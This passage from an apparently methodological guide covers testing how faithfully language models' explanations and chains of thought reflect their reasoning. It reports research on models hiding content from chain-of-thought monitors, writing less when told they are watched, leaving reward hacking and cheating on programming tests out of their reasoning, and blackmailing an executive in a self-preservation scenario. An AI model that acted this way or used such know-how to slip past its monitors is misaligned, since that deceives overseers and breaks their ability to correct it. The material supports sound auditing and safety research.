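A tester with a limited budget can start from one base prompt and change one thing at a time:

- **The base prompt, unchanged.** Run it at least five times, to find out how much the explanations vary without any change in wording.
- **Three paraphrases.** Restructure the sentences in at least one of them, and keep the labels, thresholds and output fields fixed.
- **A different role,** such as a generic assistant, a professional and a specialist.
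- **A different layout.** Pawar and colleagues compared 13 formats, which included numbers, letters and bullet points, plain text and JSON (a structured data format), and several tones of instruction. Some of their prompts also told the model that this was an evaluation.
- **The explanation before the answer, then after it.** In Siegel and colleagues' 2024 experiments with the largest Llama 2 model, putting the answer first raised the correlation between a word's effect and its mention from 0.30 to 0.41 on sentence pairs, but lowered it from 0.24 to 0.17 on a common-sense task. With a different metric the effect of this order can reach 73 points, as the section on judges and metrics describes.
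- **No exemplars, then a balanced set.** Spread the correct answers evenly over the options, shuffle the order of the exemplars, and try both short and long explanations in them.
- **An irrelevant insertion,** about as long as any hint the tester plans to use.

Prompts that fail the same-question test can still be worth running. An auditor may want to know both what would have changed a decision and what was enough to produce it. But the results should be reported separately, because averaging them would mix real differences between the questions with instability in the model.

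Ten prompts, 100 questions and five runs of each come to 5,000 calls per model. The repeated runs are the most important part to keep, even though they are the easiest to cut, because they measure how much explanations vary when the prompt stays the same. Suppose two explanations from different paraphrases cite the same main reason 80% of the time. If two runs of the base prompt agree only 85% of the time, the paraphrase accounts for about 5 percentage points of disagreement, not 20.

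## How far instructions reshape the reasoning text, and what training fixes

When testers reword a prompt, any change in the explanation is a side effect. A more direct test is to instruct the model to reason in a particular way and count how often it complies. The less often it complies, the more of its chain of thought comes from the model rather than the prompt.

### Giving instructions about the reasoning

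In March 2026, OpenAI, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, introduced a measure of this called *chain-of-thought controllability*. The tester takes a problem from an existing benchmark and adds a harmless instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid a certain keyword or end every sentence with a given word. The score is

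controllability = traces that obey the instruction / all traces

The test suite has more than 13,000 such tasks, built from science and general-knowledge questions, tool use and software repairs. The 13 reasoning models that OpenAI tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the instruction in 2.7% of its chains of thought, but in 61.9% of cases when it applied to the final answer. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, and then kept breaking it.

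Changes to the prompt made little difference. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance by up to 4 percentage points. An automated search for better prompts improved compliance with the instructions used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new ones. Larger open-weight models complied somewhat more often. Longer reasoning lowered compliance, as did reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. During one such run on mathematics, the compliance score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fell by more than a factor of ten. Compliance also tended to fall after reasoning training across four families of models.

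A prompt can change a model's reasoning without controlling how it changes, so this need not conflict with the experiments in which rewording a prompt changed a model's reasons. Most of those experiments also examined self-explanations, which are part of the model's visible output, and Claude followed instructions far more often there than in its reasoning. A tester therefore probably has much more influence over an explanation requested afterwards than over a chain of thought.

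### A habit of starting with "Okay"

Low compliance could mean that a model can't reason in the requested form, or only that it fails to start that way. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that much of the problem is at the start. The probability that Qwen3-32B would open its reasoning with the token "Okay" was 99.89% without any instruction about form and 99.40% with one. The instruction made suitable openings more likely, but their total probability stayed below 0.25%.

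The researchers then stopped two models from opening with their usual words and let them continue freely from whatever they chose instead. They also tried this with a worked example of compliant reasoning in the prompt. They averaged the scores over eight instructions and gave partial credit.

| Condition | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Usual opening words unavailable | 25.4% | 22.5% |
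| Usual opening words unavailable, plus a worked example | 49.0% | 37.4% |

Both models could therefore follow the instructions much more often than the basic test suggested. Van Deventer and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that raised scores, one with a little fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) and the other with stronger prompts and demonstrations. Another model, GLM-5.2, already had more varied openings and scored 50.0% with the instruction alone. That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's maximum of 15.4%, because the tasks and scoring differ.

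A controllability score therefore also depends on how the model is elicited. OpenAI's low figures reflect what a customer would probably get by typing an instruction into a chat window. They are less informative about what someone could get by also setting the decoding rule, as the researchers did here. The resistance is real, but at least part of it comes from how the model habitually begins its reasoning.

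### Newer models need to write less

By November, OpenAI was less reassuring. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how stages of development affect controllability and a model's ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. That ability matters because a model that can solve a problem without writing doesn't need its chain of thought as working memory.

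They found that models with lower *perplexity* after initial training were better at reasoning without writing. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The basic aim of initial training is to lower this number, so the finding suggests that ordinary progress in training makes written reasoning less necessary. The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the same correlation.

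Some changes in architecture also helped models reason without writing. The post by draganover cites reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token. If so, Astra could use these repeated passes for sequential work that other models need text to do.

Pachocki and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability, whereas in the March results reinforcement learning reduced it. Both findings could be right if the effect depends on the tasks and data used in training. An outsider who knows only that a developer used reinforcement learning can't tell whether it raised or lowered the controllability score. The OpenAI researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor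 as models become more capable.

In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reported a similar trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong student of competition mathematics about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way were estimated to take about 6 minutes.

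The same article reports OpenAI's finding that AI agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. But in March, a similar notice had barely improved models' ability to follow instructions about the form of their reasoning. A sentence in the prompt may thus affect the length of the reasoning while having little influence on its style.

### Does formatting say anything about omissions?

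A sceptic could object that none of this matters much for evidence, because an auditor worries that a model will leave out an inconvenient reason, and whether it can write in capital letters seems to have little to do with that. OpenAI concedes that its tasks are proxies and that an ideal test would study models with their own motives to evade a monitor.

Van Deventer and colleagues ranked twelve models on each of eight instructions and measured how closely the rankings correlated. Six instructions asked for an addition or a change of style, such as numbering the sentences or writing in Spanish. The other two asked the model to leave out either a specified word or first-person expressions. The average correlation was 0.61 among the first six, and the other two correlated at 0.74. Between the two groups, the average was −0.29, so models that were good at one kind of instruction tended, if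 anything, to be worse at the other, a pattern hidden by a single controllability score that averages all eight.

The researchers then compared each ability with monitorability, using tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's earlier evaluation suite. In a physics test, a second model read the chain of thought and tried to identify which theorems the first had used. Models that complied better with instructions about additions and style tended to be more monitorable, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.74. Models that were better at omitting a word or avoiding the first person tended to be less monitorable, with correlations of −0.55 and −0.37. But on a set of moral judgments, all eight correlations were positive. The sample was only twelve models, and most scored near the maximum on the physics test and near the minimum on the moral one, so small errors could change their ranking.

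The objection therefore seems mostly right about formatting, though perhaps not entirely. Van Deventer and colleagues cite an experiment by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels, who trained models on documents about monitoring. Controllability scores for adding a set phrase to the start of each sentence predicted how much less open the models' reasoning then became, but scores for changing the case of letters did not.

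AISI tested something closer to the auditor's question by asking models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI limits the finding to tests with an explicit instruction and gives no figures for how often models omit such content in ordinary use.

Models also leave things out of their reasoning text without being told to, as the hint tests showed. Even with better instructions, a low controllability score can't rule out these omissions, because they don't require the model to follow any instruction about its reasoning. A low score is evidence that the prompt isn't controlling the text, but an auditor needs separate evidence that the text is complete.

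### Training a model to explain itself

If instructions have limited power over the link between a model's reasons and its answers, training has more. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained two versions of Tulu-2, a model based on Llama 2, to give more faithful self-explanations. To estimate the model's true reasons, they blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's own answer fell:

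influence of w = p(answer | text) − p(answer | text with w blanked out)

The word with the greatest influence became the model explanation. The researchers turned these words into 50,000 training examples in one of three styles. In the first, the model names the most important word. In the second, it blanks the word out, and in the third it changes a word so that its answer should change. An explanation counted as faithful if making the edit did change the answer. The larger model had these scores for judging the sentiment of short texts:

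| Style of explanation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most important word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Change a word to reverse the answer | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training on correct answers to the same task, without explanations, had little effect or lowered the scores. The final figures for the first two styles are low but close to what was possible, because even when the researchers chose the word by direct measurement, blanking it out changed this model's answer only about 30% of the time. The improvement did not extend to a task about how two sentences relate, where the faithfulness of the same model's edits fell from 24.3% to 19.2%.

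Training a model in one style of explanation also improved its explanations in the others. A model trained only to name important words got better at editing a sentence to reverse its own answer. Doi and colleagues suggest that training may improve a general ability to give faithful explanations. The improvement may be narrower than that, because all three styles depend on finding the same influential word, and the researchers used nearly the same operation to create the training examples and to score the results. Either way, the model gave a more faithful explanation in response to the same prompt after its weights had changed.

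### Training the chain of thought

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried something similar with the chain of thought. Their method samples several traces for one question and checks whether each answer is more likely after its own chain of thought than after the others. For trace i, with chain of thought tᵢ and answer aᵢ, the reward is

rᵢ = (1/|aᵢ|) × [log p(aᵢ | x, tᵢ) − log((1/n) × Σₖ p(aᵢ | x, tₖ))]

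where n is the number of traces and |aᵢ| is the length of the answer in tokens. Suppose there are two traces, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the answer is equally likely after both, the reward is zero, however honest the reasoning may be. The method also penalises changes in which answers follow a given chain of thought, to discourage the model from giving ordinary words a private meaning.

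In one experiment, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning. On difficult science questions, a judge model's average rating of how complete and readable the chains of thought were fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training with the new reward recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The initial decline was modest, and all of these ratings come from a single judge model.

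Another experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers began with a small Qwen model that often cheated on programming tests and, because of earlier training, rarely showed it in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training it caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor was the same throughout, so the change came from what the model wrote and did. Longer reasoning wasn't the main cause, because the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating by a comparison model trained to write equally long chains of thought.

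Anwar and colleagues describe monitorability as "a trainable attribute of the policy", meaning the trained model. They note that training can improve it in two ways. A model may keep its strategy and reveal it, or switch to one that its reasoning describes better. A better score therefore doesn't show that the model now describes its earlier strategy more truthfully. Training made the reasoning text more informative, but after allowing for length, the researchers found no meaningful increase in controllability, or how easily the text can be directed, at least on the science questions.

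### From one version to the next

Training can also weaken the link. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the reasoning text. The share of reward hacks (cases where a model gets a high score by cheating) that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the reasoning mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. Developers can also change how informative the reasoning is without intending to. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that reasoning can become less informative even when training judges only the outputs. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the opposite side effect, in which reinforcement learning with checkable answers made reasoning easier to monitor.

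The link between reasons and answers can be stable within one version of a model and still change in the next, and the direction of the change can be hard to predict. In October 2026, Cheng observed that Gemini 3.1 Pro still had higher controllability than any current model. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind acknowledges Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. If those predecessors include 3.1 Pro, controllability and monitorability both fell between the two versions, although researchers usually expect one to fall as the other rises.

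A test result is therefore specific to the model version as well as to the test conditions. An auditor who had measured how much the first Qwen model's reasoning revealed would have had to measure it again after the next round of training, even with the same programming problems and the same monitor.

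## Sampling many reasoning traces instead of reading one

A model can give different reasons each time it runs, even when the prompt and model version are fixed. An auditor who reads only one trace can't tell whether other traces would give quite different reasons, and has to sample more to find out. The decoding rule determines what those samples can show.

### What temperature zero hides

Before each token, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. At temperature T, software turns the scores into probabilities:

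p(w) = exp(z_w / T) / Σᵥ exp(z_v / T)

Suppose that at temperature 1 a trace has two possible openings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. At 0.5 these become 69% and 31%, and at 0.2, 88% and 12%. Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature approaches zero, always picks the first opening. A tester who uses it will never see the second, even though the model's scores haven't changed.

The greedy answer can even be one that the model gives only a minority of the time. Suppose the 60% opening leads to answer A 55% of the time and otherwise to B, while the 40% opening always leads to B. Sampling at temperature 1 then gives B in 67% of runs. Greedy decoding could still follow the 60% opening to A, and the auditor would then read an argument for an answer that the model gives in a third of sampled runs.

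Users of reasoning models rarely get greedy traces. Developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), partly because low temperatures can cause repetitive loops. Temperature can also change how two prompts compare. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), chain-of-thought prompting was 5 to 8 points less accurate than a plain prompt at temperatures of 0.4 to 0.7, but the gap closed or reversed at 0 and at 1. Those results concern answers, not explanations, but they are a good reason to test at the temperature users will get.

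Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee the same text twice, as the experiment with financial advisors showed. Computers round the results of additions, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this affects ordinary users because a server processes each request in a batch with other people's requests, and a different batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in their scores can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may change too.

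In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, or about three of the test's 30 questions. On a larger mathematics test, the deviation was about 1 point, yet the length of the model's response to a given question still varied by some 2,800 tokens. Accuracy can therefore stay nearly constant while the text changes substantially. Calculating at 32-bit precision removed nearly all of the variation.

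The software that runs the model also affects its output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the component that computes attention, a core operation in a transformer, and got different text on 39% to 55% of prompts. Judge models have the same weakness, so a score could change even though the explanation hasn't. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that people who use judge models tend to assume that greedy decoding is repeatable.

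A tester can sample traces and still get repeatable results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that keeps the calculations the same however requests are batched and lets the user set a random seed for each request. This makes a sampled trace reproducible at temperatures above zero, though the model runs about 34% slower on average. Customers of a hosted model usually can't control any of this, so they should save every trace.

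### Cutting a trace and sampling the rest

Sampling whole traces shows how often a model gives a reason. It doesn't show whether the reason affected what the model did. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, test this by resampling from the middle of a trace:

1. Choose a sentence in the trace. Delete it and everything after it, but keep everything before it.
2. Have the model continue from the cut 100 times.
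3. Keep the continuations in which the next sentence differs in meaning from the deleted one.
4. Label the outcome of each continuation, and compare these outcomes with those that follow when the original sentence stays in place.

They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(a) is the share of continuations that end in outcome a without the sentence, and Q(a) is the share with it, then

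importance = Σₐ P(a) × log(P(a) / Q(a))

A result of zero means that the sentence made no difference to the outcomes.

After a sentence is deleted, the model may write the same idea again two sentences later, which makes the deleted sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore also count how many rounds of resampling it takes before an idea stops reappearing, which they call its *resilience*. A stricter version of the importance measure uses only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

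### A stated motive for blackmail

They applied the method to a scenario by Lynch and colleagues in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." A reader could easily conclude that these models blackmailed the executive to save themselves.

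Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models and resampled them at temperature 0.7. In all four models, sentences about self-preservation were the easiest kind to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the outcome were a choice between blackmail and no blackmail, each starting near 50%, that would be a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding such sentences to traces also had almost no effect.

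Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat, mattered more. The simpler measure had given all kinds of sentence about the same importance because it didn't account for ideas that came back.

So the stated reason did little to cause the action. The models may still have been motivated by survival, because deleting a sentence from the reasoning leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, and the model may respond to them without writing anything about survival. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding, not definitive evidence about whether models try to preserve themselves. It also comes from a single scenario. But an auditor who quoted the survival sentence to explain the blackmail would have relied on a sentence even though removing it barely changes what the model does.

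Testers have often edited reasoning by hand instead, for example by inserting a sentence that expresses doubt. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with the model's own sentences, which they obtained by resampling at the same point and keeping those with the intended meaning. Handwritten sentences, and sentences borrowed from other traces or models, hardly changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored 11% of their own sentences, compared with 24% to 28% of the others. A tester who inserts a sentence the model didn't write and sees no effect may wrongly conclude that the reasoning doesn't matter.

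### Influence without a false sentence

Resampling can also reveal an influence that no trace mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with and without a professor's opinion favouring a wrong answer. They ran each version 100 times and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

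They then copied the start of that trace, one sentence longer each time, into a prompt that contained no hint, and let the model finish it 100 times. Any bias towards the hinted answer could now come only from the reasoning text. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences. With the hint present, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often. Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. The hint affects many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, so an auditor who looks for one false sentence may not find it.

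In their third case, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and the researchers changed only the name on each résumé. They sampled 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name, grouped sentences with similar meanings, and measured how the chance of a "yes" changed after each kind of sentence. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified made a "no" more likely. Differences in how often each kind of sentence appeared for Black women and White men tended to shift decisions in the direction of the bias found in earlier research, though the correlation was modest (0.25). On average, the presence or absence of these sentences statistically accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between the two groups, but the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

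Models almost never mention race or gender when they reason about job candidates. A single trace that rejects a candidate as overqualified looks reasonable. The problem is visible only across many traces, when that argument appears more often for one group than for another.

Comparing cuts at different points in a trace needs another control. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut traces from two small models on 89 mathematics problems and allowed 1,024 tokens for each continuation. The reasoning before a late cut can look like a breakthrough simply because the rest of the solution now fits within that limit. Bulut therefore had the models start again from scratch with the same total number of tokens. By the study's criteria, the existing reasoning provided something that a fresh start could not in only one of 178 combinations of problem and model. Comparing continuations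 from the same cut, as in the blackmail test, largely avoids this problem.

### The hint test with repeated samples

The hint test changes in a similar way when the tester samples many answers. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the evaluation suite by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, runs each question repeatedly with and without the hint. Suppose the hint favours B, and the shares of answers are as follows:

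| Answer | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% |
| B | 30% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 5% |
| D | 20% | 10% |

The *total effect* of the hint is the change in the share of hinted answers:

total effect = p(B | hint) − p(B | no hint) = 60% − 30% = 30 points

In 100 runs with the hint, the model answers B 60 times. At most 30 of those runs would have reached B anyway, so at least 30 reached it because of the hint. The minimum share of hinted answers due to the hint is therefore

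total effect / p(B | hint) = 30% / 60% = 50%

The true share could be higher. If some runs that would have answered B without the hint gave a different answer with it, the hint must have caused more than 30 of the 60 B answers, and these figures are consistent with it having caused all 60.

None of this shows whether the hint changed the answer in a particular trace. A trace that answers B and doesn't mention the hint might come from a run that would have reached B anyway, in which case the trace omitted nothing. Using the same random seed with and without the hint doesn't solve the problem, because the same random numbers apply to different choices once the two texts diverge.

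The tester can still draw a conclusion about the whole set. If only 20 of the 60 traces include a statement that the hint influenced the answer, then at least 10 of the 30 or more answers that the hint caused must have come without one. Guan and colleagues use the same reasoning to score a monitor. It gets full marks for catching the hint on that question if it detects use of the hint in at least half of the 60 traces, regardless of which ones.

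Older hint tests, such as those by Turpin and colleagues and by Chua and Evans, compared one greedy answer given without the hint to one given with it, and attributed any switch to the hinted option to the hint. If greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable, it would have the advantage of pairing each trace with the single answer the model would have given without the hint. But irrelevant changes to a prompt can also make a model switch answers, and repeatable decoding wouldn't rule that out.

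The greedy comparison can also miss real effects. Suppose a hint raises B from 5% to 35% of sampled answers while A falls from 60% to 40%. If the greedy answer is the most common one, it is A with and without the hint. The tester then discards the question, even though the hint caused at least 30 of every 35 B answers, or 86%.

### Few questions survive the filter

Repeated sampling makes the hint test more accurate but leaves fewer questions to test, because Guan and colleagues drop questions on which the hint has too little effect. On those questions, the monitor's task is trivial. If a hint raises the share of traces that answer B from 30% to 31%, the monitor gets a perfect score for catching the hint by flagging one in 31 of the traces that answer B.

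In August 2026, outside researchers ran this test on three DeepSeek models and found that most questions never passed the filter. The table shows the average share that passed.

| Dataset | Questions | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 90 | 20% | 19% | 24% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 445 | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 500 | 5% | 3% | 3% |

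The suite's rules exclude a dataset if fewer than 10% of its questions survive, so MATH would drop out. On the other datasets, each model has its own set of surviving questions, so one model may look more monitorable than another only because its hints worked on easier questions. A tester could compare models on the questions that survived for both, but there may not be many. If survival on GPQA were unrelated between two models at 16% each, they would share only about 11 of the 445 questions. A stronger hint would help some models more than others.

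The critics also found problems with another kind of test in the suite, which sets programming tasks that should be impossible without cheating. Any program that passes every check counts as cheating. But one task limited the solution to 96 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid one in 93. Counting only unjustified cheating, instead of every program that passed, raised the monitorability score by about 17 points on the tasks with a length limit. The score therefore depends partly on how the tester defines the behaviour, a problem similar to disagreement between judges.

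### Thinking longer and asking again

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor, based on 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. The monitorability score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags every trace scores zero, so a longer chain of thought doesn't score well merely by mentioning everything.

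A smaller model set to think for longer could also come close to a larger model in ability while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the drawback of using the smaller model this way a "monitorability tax". It trained each model in that comparison only once, and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

*Lie to Me* (2026), by contrast, found no consistent relationship between chain-of-thought length and faithfulness across 12 models. The two results are compatible because models that write different amounts also differ in their training and behavior. Raising one model's thinking budget may make its reasoning more informative, but an auditor comparing several models shouldn't assume that the one that writes the most is the most faithful.

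A token limit can undo the benefit of longer thinking. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on school mathematics with thinking switched on and a limit of 256 tokens. Every response reached the limit while the model was still reasoning, and accuracy was 8.4%. In a hint test, a trace cut off this way may seem to omit the hint when the model just hadn't got to it yet. The tester should report how many traces reached the limit and leave them out of the count of omissions.

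OpenAI also tried asking the model about its behaviour afterwards. It kept the original prompt, chain of thought and answer in the conversation and added a question about the property being monitored, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Across four OpenAI reasoning models, this improved monitorability on average, especially when the model had originally thought for only a short time. Repeating the question and giving the monitor all the new chains of thought improved it further. The improvement was smaller if the monitor saw only the model's replies and not its reasoning.

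These results are preliminary, and OpenAI tried only a few questions. A follow-up question also reveals what the tester is looking for, so the model might admit to something it didn't do. Testers could measure how often that happens by asking the same question after runs without the hint.

### Do greedy results survive sampling?

Some findings hold whether or not the tester samples. As described earlier, the share of question pairs on which GPT-4o-mini's reasoning contradicted itself hardly changed across three temperatures. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a more limited check in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They estimated from the internals of nine models when each had settled on an answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the chain of thought. The two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In the most common mismatch, the model had already settled on its answer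 but kept reasoning.

Those results all came from greedy decoding. Li, Yang and colleagues then tested two pairs of model and task at temperature 0.6, with 60 questions per pair and three samples per question. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 60.0% for a Llama model on mathematics and rose from 95.0% to 97.2% for a DeepSeek model on a planning task. All three samples gave the same answer on 75% of the mathematics questions and 93% of the planning questions. The researchers conclude that the pattern isn't an artefact of greedy decoding.

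This is fair evidence that the answers were stable, at least for the planning task. But the check didn't remeasure when the models settled on an answer, and three traces can reach the same answer for different reasons. Anyone extending a result about explanations from greedy decoding to normal use should rerun the explanation measure on sampled traces.

### How many samples are enough?

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, and the tester samples n independent runs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

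margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when p is 50%. For rates near that level, the tester needs these numbers of runs:

| Margin of error | Runs to measure one rate | Runs per condition to compare two |
|---|---|---|
| ±20 points | 25 | 49 |
| ±10 points | 97 | 193 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 769 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 4,802 |

With 100 continuations per sentence, Macar and colleagues' estimate for a single sentence therefore has a margin of error of about 10 points, although averaging over many sentences narrows it. Their requirement that a hint raise the share of hinted answers by 10 points is also lenient with 100 runs per version, so a few of the 40 questions may have qualified by chance.

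The same applies to the earlier calculation. If the rates of 30% and 60% come from 100 runs each, the total effect is 30 points, give or take 13. The minimum share of hinted answers caused by the hint, calculated earlier as half, could then be anywhere from about 30% to 64%. With 692 runs per version, the margin falls to 5 points and the range narrows to about 43% to 56%.

Very small samples can mislead. Bulut points out that a model that succeeds half the time will succeed in at least three of four attempts 31% of the time. Requiring at least six successes in eight attempts lowers this to 14%. When Bulut doubled the number of attempts on 148 ambiguous cases from four to eight, 55 of them still had between three and five successes. More sampling doesn't always turn a mixed result into a clear one, because some behaviours occur about half the time.

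For rare behaviours, the tester needs enough runs to see the behaviour at all. The number that gives a 95% chance of at least one occurrence is

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

or 299 runs for a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, and 2,995 for one that occurs 0.1% of the time. Seeing nothing in 100 runs rules out, at the same level of confidence, only rates above about 3%.

These figures apply to one question under one elicitation condition. Supporting a claim about many questions requires testing many questions, and extra runs on the same few can't replace them. The formulas also don't account for differences between servers. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting averages and error bars over several sampled runs, and using more runs when the test is small and the model uses 16-bit precision.

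Resampling within a trace costs much more than sampling whole traces. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, track how a model's likely answer changes as it reasons by sampling N continuations every s tokens. For a trace of K tokens, this takes

N × (⌈K / s⌉ + 1)

continuations, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With their usual settings of 16 continuations every 16 tokens, a 600-token trace needs 624. Doubling the length of the trace roughly quadruples the number of tokens to generate, because there are twice as many cuts and the average continuation is twice as long. And 16 continuations give a margin of about 24 points at each cut. An auditor with a limited budget would do better to sample whole traces first, find the reasons that recur, and resample heavily only at the sentences on which the claim depends.

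## Choosing the judge and the faithfulness metric

Once a tester has sampled the traces, a judge has to label them, and different judges can give the same traces different scores. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) had three judges label the same 10,276 traces, and the judges rated 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the traces faithful.

### Three judges, one set of traces

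The traces came from hint tests on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Young gave the models 498 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science, each with five types of hint pointing to a wrong answer, and kept the traces in which a model switched to that answer. These were the judges:

- a program that searched each trace for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested"
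- a pipeline that ran the same search and passed any trace without a match to a panel of three models, which voted
- Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer

The table compares the pipeline with Sonnet. A sycophancy hint is someone's opinion about the answer, and a consistency hint is an earlier answer attributed to the model. The other hints put the answer in data attached to the question, in leaked grading code, or in information the model supposedly obtained without permission.

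| Hint | Traces | Faithful (pipeline) | Faithful (Sonnet) | Traces on which they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 44% |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 49% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 29% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 18% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 19% |

The pipeline's and Sonnet's overall rates differ by 43 points for sycophancy hints but only 3 for grader hints. Even so, the two judges disagreed on 19% of the grader traces. The pipeline alone accepted 313 of them and Sonnet alone accepted 230, so most of the disagreement cancelled out in the totals. An auditor who wants to quote a particular trace can't assume that two judges with similar overall rates would label it the same way.

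The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the pipeline (98.9%) but seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. QwQ-32B and Seed-1.6-Flash were the two least faithful models under both judges. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, though with only 12 models its 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

Young's companion paper, *Lie to Me*, uses Sonnet's labels for its main results. One of its hypotheses was that models would be least open about metadata and grader hints, but in Sonnet's labels they were least open about consistency and sycophancy hints. With the pipeline's labels, they would have been least open about metadata hints, as predicted, and most open about sycophancy hints.

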